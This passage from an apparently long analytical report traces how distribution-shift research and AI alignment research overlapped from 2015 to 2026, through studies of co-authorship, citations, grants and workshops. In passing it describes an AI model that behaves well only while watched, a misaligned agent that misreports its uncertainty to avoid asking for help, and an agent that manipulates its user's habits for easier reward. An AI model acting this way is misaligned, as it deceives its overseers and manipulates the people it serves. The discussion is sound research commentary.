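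Plaut argues that no training can cover every situation, and that the data sometimes don't determine the right answer. If a coffee-making robot has never seen a vase on the counter, nothing in its training shows whether breaking one is acceptable. Plaut therefore wants systems to detect when they are uncertain and ask for help or do something safe.

Plaut and colleagues tried this with the coin game, letting the agent hand control at any moment to a mentor that knew to get the coin. Standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple rules did better. Under the first, the agent asked when it had no strong preference for any action. Under the second, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to ask in levels that took longer. The second rule works only because running to the wrong end of a level does no harm.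 If reaching the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late.

The team added a few sentences to the instructions for 144 simulated tasks involving software tools, telling language models to quit if they could not rule out bad consequences. Across 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that the experiment did not test a general reminder to be safe, which might have worked as well.

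In another project, 15 language models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets. Models fine-tuned for chat gave unreliable probabilities for their answers, but they were still more likely to be right when more confident. A cautious system could use this confidence to decide when to ask for help.

There is also a mathematical result. An agent that learns by trial and error cannot avoid a fatal mistake if it can only discover the mistake by making it. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Over *T* steps,

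(reward lost compared with the mentor) / *T* → 0 and (requests for help) / *T* → 0

The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar each situation is and that lessons carry over between similar situations. The coin experiment suggests that measuring unfamiliarity will be hard in practice. A later result does not need a mentor and lets the agent explore gradually outward from familiar situations, but it requires a fallback action that is always safe.

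The main objection is that such a general account can hide different causes of failure. A pneumonia model used with a new scanner lacks information that a radiologist could supply, whereas a model that behaves only while people are watching may already have all the information it needs. Plaut concedes that "trying to be safe and failing" differs from not trying, and that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. The proposed answer is to train agents to be unsure of their objective, so that they have a reason to ask. This training would have to happen before an agent acquired a wrong goal, and the experiments do not test it.

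Plaut's use of the medical evidence has a similar weakness. Plaut lists the pneumonia study among failures "causing real harm", although the study used stored X-rays and affected nobody's care. Plaut is otherwise careful about the framework's limits. The framework leaves out problems already present in training, harm from interactions among individually safe agents, and most privacy problems, and Plaut offers it as one useful way among several of looking at safety.

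### Health advice from general-purpose models

Chatbots now give medical advice directly, so the two kinds of failure can occur in one product. OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, and on HealthBench Professional, which covers use by clinicians. On the professional version, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5.

These scores depend on how OpenAI measures them. Longer answers can earn more points without being more useful, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On the original HealthBench, the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 before this adjustment and 56.5 after it, while Astra scored 56.9 before and 58.3 after. Neither score measures whether a model's advice changes when a patient describes the same chest pain in different words.

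OpenAI's mental health tests come closer to testing a model in a new setting, because a simulated user responds to what the model says and the conversation can drift from its starting point. Graders check every reply instead of only the last. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests, which measure whether replies follow OpenAI's policies, not whether patients fare better.

### Old methods under new names

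Some of this work deliberately builds on earlier research. Plaut cites the 2009 book on dataset shift and tested existing detectors before concluding they were inadequate. In its fixed tests of resistance to misuse, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacking model that it had not used in training, much as Gilmer and colleagues had recommended in 2018.

Other methods look more like reinvention. Li and colleagues' measure of distance from the training data resembles the test for shift that the Toronto researchers ran on hospital records, but they cite recent work on choosing fine-tuning data, not WILDS or the older research on covariate shift. The remedy in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* follows the same logic as DeGrave and colleagues' advice to collect balanced X-ray data. Domingues and colleagues exclude questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data, much as WILDS tests a model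 on hospitals absent from its training data. WILDS records which hospital each image came from, but a language model's original training text is enormous and usually secret, so researchers often cannot tell whether a question is new to the model.

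## How far the two research communities joined, 2015–2026

Missing citations like these suggest that researchers studying language models and those studying distribution shift often did not read each other's papers, but a few examples can't show how common that was. Records of co-authorship, citations, research funding and workshop speakers provide broader evidence. None of them directly measures whether hospital failures persuaded anyone to work on alignment, but together they give a rough idea of how close the two communities became.

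### Who wrote papers together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, covering 2020 to 2025. They looked for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as safety, those that matched only ethics terms as ethics, and the 9.5% that matched both as mixed. They classified authors the same way, using the terms in all their papers.

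The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. The figure would have been about 51% if authors had chosen partners without regard to field.

The 83.1% hides a large group of people, however. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and that the figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. For every collaboration between a safety author and an ethics author, there were therefore 0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 2.77 within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics, so

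share within a group = (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, so the calculation cannot have counted mixed authors as a third group, even though they made up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network. It must have either omitted them or assigned each one to a single side, and both choices hide the people most likely to connect the two fields.

Some of the other results are also weaker than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. When they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration arises because a few people have very many co-authors. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. But they connected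 only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

The gap between safety and ethics is probably real, but it is different from the gap between reliability and alignment. The safety terms include "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution" and "AI robustness" alongside "reward hacking" and "existential risk". A researcher who tests image classifiers and another who worries about extinction therefore both count as safety authors, even if they have never spoken. "AI in healthcare" is an ethics term, so a paper about distribution shift in hospitals could count as mixed, unless the language model filtered it out as an application of AI to another field. The sample also leaves out medical journals, where many of the hospital failures were reported, and the forums where much of the discussion of alignment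 took place.

### Which papers belong to AI safety

Citations can show influence between people who never work together. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's map of papers grouped by citations to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people. They found eight relevant clusters containing 15,197 papers, less than 1% of AI research. Three of the clusters, with 6,154 papers, were about robustness, and the largest of those dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples.

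Toner and Acharya did not search for "distributional shift", because researchers used the term in so many areas of machine learning. Their map therefore can't show how much work there was on the subject. The term's wide use also suggests that by 2022 an interest in distribution shift was a very weak sign that someone thought of themselves as a safety researcher.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016, tried to turn worries about advanced AI into ordinary machine learning research. The map places it in a ninth cluster, on AI risks and futures, rather than in any of the robustness clusters. The other most-cited works in that cluster include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Because citations determine the clusters, the paper seems to have had closer ties to debates about the future of AI than to the technical literature on robustness.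 Many robustness researchers may still have cited it, since the map places each paper in only one cluster.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, see a more unified field. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found mainly through a database search in November 2023. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data. Work on existential risk fell into the rarest of their eight categories, "undesirable behavior". They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that reducing it to existential risk may drive away researchers who could contribute.

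The review shows that much practical work fits a broad definition of AI safety, but it is weaker evidence that the people doing the work saw themselves as one field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so they were bound to find robustness research. Papers also had to express a need for safe AI, but that requirement was loose enough to admit a well-known paper on domain-adversarial training, a kind of feature alignment. The reviewers left out forum posts, which would have added more about existential risk. They also left out papers useful in only one field, which probably removed many medical studies and may partly explain why changing distributions were their second-rarest category.

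Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from a list of 35 laboratories and other groups. Distribution shift was one of seven concerns that appeared often in both collections. Safety papers mostly examined whether a model's performance would decline, while ethics papers often examined whether a model that treated groups fairly would continue to do so. However, one of the researchers assigned these categories from titles and abstracts, and the two communities could share a concern without using each other's methods.

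The wording of the safety papers also grew more like that of the ethics papers over time, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound more alike. As in their earlier review, they excluded safety papers on particular applications, such as electrical grids. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems had funded research on electrical grids.

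Definitions can therefore create or remove a divide between the two communities. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* searched for "trustworthy AI" with 13 keywords that grouped safety, reliability, robustness and fairness together. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* (2025) lists distribution shift under "Robustness & Reliability" and includes misgeneralization among its examples. Researchers on either topic belong under that heading, but sharing it doesn't show whether their work is relevant to each other.

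### Grants for robustness research

Funding provides clearer evidence of an intended connection. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Percy Liang in 2021, it said it hoped to speed up technical progress and prepare younger researchers to work on alignment. Under the first grant, it had planned to ask for a detailed update about every six months, talk informally about once a month, and encourage discussion between Liang, its advisers and the other researchers it funded.

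Besides Liang's funding, twelve grants for research on robustness and machine learning security went to universities in the United States and Germany, totaling about $5.4 million. The largest was $1.43 million from Open Philanthropy for Aleksander Madry's work at MIT. Most of the announcements describe the subject as adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Open Philanthropy explained its gift for work by Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr at Stanford on the grounds that security research examines how models perform in the worst case, and so may help ensure that they do the right thing in general.

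Only one of the twelve announcements mentions distribution shift. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* describes $320,000 for Robin Jia to study out-of-distribution generalization as well as adversarial robustness. None of the twelve mentions hospitals or patients. The funding went to people with relevant skills, but it mostly paid for research on deliberate attacks, not on the changes in patients and equipment that had caused problems in medicine.

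Several recipients also took part in workshops on distribution shift at NeurIPS:

| Researcher | Open Philanthropy's support | Part in a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | $1,337,600, then $1,500,000 | Co-author of several papers, 2021 |
| Aleksander Madry | $1,430,000 | Speaker, 2021 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 | Speaker, 2023 |
| Wieland Brendel | $590,000 | Co-author of a featured paper, 2023 |
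| Matthias Bethge | $575,000 | Co-author of the same paper, 2023 |
| Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 and $343,235 | Speaker, 2023 |

A funder could thus see someone as a safety researcher while a conference audience saw the same person as a reliability researcher. This is good evidence that the communities overlapped, but weaker evidence that researchers adopted the funder's concerns. Open Philanthropy, for example, described its grant to Schmidt as support for early-career research on adversarial robustness, which Schmidt could have considered worthwhile for many reasons.

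### Workshops on safety and on distribution shift

After the reliability workshops of 2016 and 2017, some organisers tried again to bring the two groups together. In 2019, Viktoriya Krakovna helped run a safety workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and one of its main aims was to unite researchers on near-term and long-term safety. About 100 people attended, but only 5 of the 35 accepted papers were on long-term safety (Krakovna 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*). Another 14 were on adversarial examples, partly because half of the near-term submissions were about them.

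Two of the five long-term papers were about distribution shift. Krueger and colleagues showed that some learning agents have an incentive to cause a shift. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could make the task easier by waking the owner early every morning, when the owner nearly always wants coffee. The robot would do this because its training rewards easy predictions. A hospital model can also change the data it later receives, as the asthma case shows, but its training does not reward it for doing so.

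In the second paper, Kenton and colleagues tested whether agents trained in a few simple simulated worlds would avoid catastrophes in new ones. Combining several models helped, as did a separate classifier that blocked dangerous actions. Both papers studied an alignment question using distribution shift, which connects the two subjects more closely than listing them in one programme does.

The workshop's panel discussed whether such connections would be useful more widely. It said that defences against adversarial examples might also help stop agents from gaming their rewards. The panel also heard a warning that solutions to near-term problems may not transfer to similar long-term ones. For instance, a defence might work for image classifiers but not be general enough for an agent that is learning what people value.

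By 2022 NeurIPS had separate workshops with very different approaches. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) announced what its organisers believed was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for researchers who explained how their work related to that risk, which required engaging with existing arguments about it or strategies for reducing it. The organisers evidently thought that many researchers would not make the connection without encouragement. They defined robustness as resistance to adversaries, which leaves out ordinary shifts such as moving a model to a different hospital, although they listed the detection of unusual inputs under monitoring.

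The distribution-shift workshop at the same conference had a different purpose. In the call for papers, its organisers invited people who develop methods and people who apply them to discuss real-world shifts (NeurIPS, 2022). The programme included talks on adapting models to new domains and on predicting the behaviour of the Earth's climate and ecosystems.

The previous year's workshop had mixed the communities more. The NeurIPS programme lists a talk by Suchi Saria on eight years of moving from practice to theory to policy on dataset shift, and a later panel with her and Madry. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt presented work with colleagues on making image models safer, in the same poster session as papers on medical records and cancer pathology. Some participants worried about advanced AI, but nothing in the programme suggests they came to discuss it. Only one title contains the word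 "alignment", which there refers to matching attributes between datasets.

The 2023 workshop came closer to alignment in a different way, by focusing on large pretrained models. The introduction to NeurIPS's *Workshop on Distribution Shifts* still used the familiar examples of hospitals, wildlife and criminal justice, and the organisers included Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa, who had led WILDS. But NeurIPS (2023) also described reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method companies use to make chatbots helpful and harmless, as an attempt to handle the shift between a model's original training text and its eventual use.

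Treating alignment as a distribution-shift problem is reasonable, and it let reliability researchers contribute to language models without changing subject. But it helps only after someone has chosen the right target, and choosing that target is a difficult part of alignment. The correct diagnosis does not depend on what the developer prefers when a hospital buys a new scanner, whereas someone has to decide which answers are good when a company trains a chatbot on human feedback. The people giving that feedback may also reward an answer because it sounds convincing.

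### Where some of the researchers went

A few robustness researchers moved into AI safety roles, as safety funders had hoped. Madry, whose group was known for work on adversarial examples, became the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. The team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's most capable models, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI moved Madry to other research the next year. Zico Kolter, who had received $330,000 from Open Philanthropy for robustness research, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee.

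The appointments of Madry and Kolter show that laboratories considered a background in robustness suitable for jobs concerned with extreme risks. They do not prove that robustness research leads people to alignment. Laboratories have commercial reasons to hire experts on attacks, and both researchers were prominent enough to attract such offers without a safety grant.

Other researchers applied similar expertise to different problems. Saria founded Bayesian Health, which sells hospitals software for detecting sepsis and other dangerous conditions. Sara Beery, who had led the camera-trap study, became a professor at MIT and continued to work on AI for ecology. Distribution shift was an obstacle to work they both already wanted to do, so they didn't particularly need an argument about advanced AI to motivate them to study it.

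Researchers could also deal with both groups while staying in academic machine learning. Raghunathan held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy before becoming a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy funded further work on adversarial examples. At the 2023 workshop on distribution shift, Raghunathan sat on a panel with Hoifung Poon, who led research on biomedical AI at Microsoft. These are well-known people, and a proper study would also follow the many students who attended the workshops and then did something else.

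### Liu and colleagues' formal connections

Theory might also connect the problems that the two communities study. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out to connect particular causes of shift to particular safety issues by comparing their mathematical definitions. They thought earlier attempts had relied on informal analogies or considered only one aspect of safety.

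They describe two kinds of connection. In the weaker kind, a method for handling a distribution shift also serves a safety goal. In the stronger kind, the shift and the safety problem are defined so similarly that researchers can adapt methods for either one to the other.

One of their stronger connections is between covariate shift, which they call individual selection bias, and data pruning. To prune data, a developer trains a model on a small part of a dataset and hopes that it will do as well as one trained on everything. If S = 1 marks the examples the developer keeps, then

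P_selected(x) = P_original(x | S = 1) ≠ P_original(x)

Because the developer chooses examples by their inputs, the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so pruning is a deliberate covariate shift. Suppose 10% of a collection of X-rays come from children, and the developer keeps a sample in which half do. To represent the original collection, each child's X-ray needs a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each adult's needs 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. A hospital could use the same importance weighting if its patients differed in age from those in the training data.

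The formal result connecting covariate shift to data pruning is sound, but most of the connection to safety rests on a plausible, informal argument about institutions. Liu and colleagues place data pruning under "AI democracy", by which they mean giving more people access to AI research. Smaller datasets make training cheaper, so researchers with less money can build and examine models, and their scrutiny may make AI safer.

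The survey's other safety categories are security, fairness and trustworthiness, and it acknowledges that the four are selected from a much wider range of issues. Fairness is closely related to the medical failures. Trustworthiness is defined as meeting users' expectations in a verifiable way. Alignment is not one of the four, although the introduction cites language models that still produce inappropriate content under distribution shift despite work on alignment. The survey joins research on distribution shift to a broad idea of safe AI, but it does not formally connect that research to the problem of a capable system with the wrong goal.

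### The argument over near-term and long-term concerns

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that splitting the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, and that the links between the two deserved more attention.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: whether someone studies current or much more advanced AI, whether the effects of interest are immediate or distant, whether those effects are well understood or speculative, and whether they are extreme. People who agree on one of these questions may disagree on another.

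Their distinctions are useful for describing Liang's research. Its experiments were near-term, since they produced measurable results on current models, but the funder paid for them for a long-term reason, the possibility of catastrophes from future models. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study also used a current model, but its purpose was to protect patients soon. Even if the two projects used identical statistics, their different purposes could lead the researchers to choose different problems next.

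People who want to bring the camps together also have to deal with the reasons for the split, and Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from each side. Critics of AI safety say that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from addressing harms people already suffer, many of them in marginalised groups. Critics of AI ethics say its recommendations can be too vague for engineers to carry out.

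Research on distribution shift mostly avoids both complaints. It can help current patients, and engineers know how to measure a model's error rate at a new hospital. This helps explain why people with such different concerns could support it. They could do so without settling their disagreement, which comes up again when a funder has to choose between a better sepsis model and a study of deceptive agents.

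Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for when people share conferences and coalitions but avoid their disagreements. They think it preserves an appearance of unity and leads researchers to rediscover each other's ideas. They recommend working on shared problems while being open about differences. They are writing about safety and ethics, but the term also fits many of the ties between reliability research and alignment. The coffee robot example is closer to what they recommend, because it applies the idea of distribution shift to a specific point about an agent's incentives.

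### Failures as evidence that products do not work

A third group used failures like those in hospitals to ask why the products were on sale. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors argued that deployed AI often does not work, and that people debating its ethics or values tend to assume it does. Their taxonomy of known failures includes impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures after deployment and misleading claims by vendors, so distribution shift is one of many possible causes.

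Raji and colleagues wanted the people who make and buy a product to establish that it works, and they pointed to existing tools such as consumer protection and product liability law. Under those laws, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if no one has solved distribution shift.

Many hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after the Michigan validation. More research on training methods would not have ended its use, but a requirement to prove that the model worked before sale, and again at each hospital, might have.

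In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Roel Dobbe had also compared the terms AI safety researchers used for accidents with real incidents. They found that the terms covered many of the problems, but that a fuller explanation had to include the people and organisations around a system. Google's eye-screening trial in Thailand fits that conclusion, because part of the remedy was to change the referral rules rather than the model.
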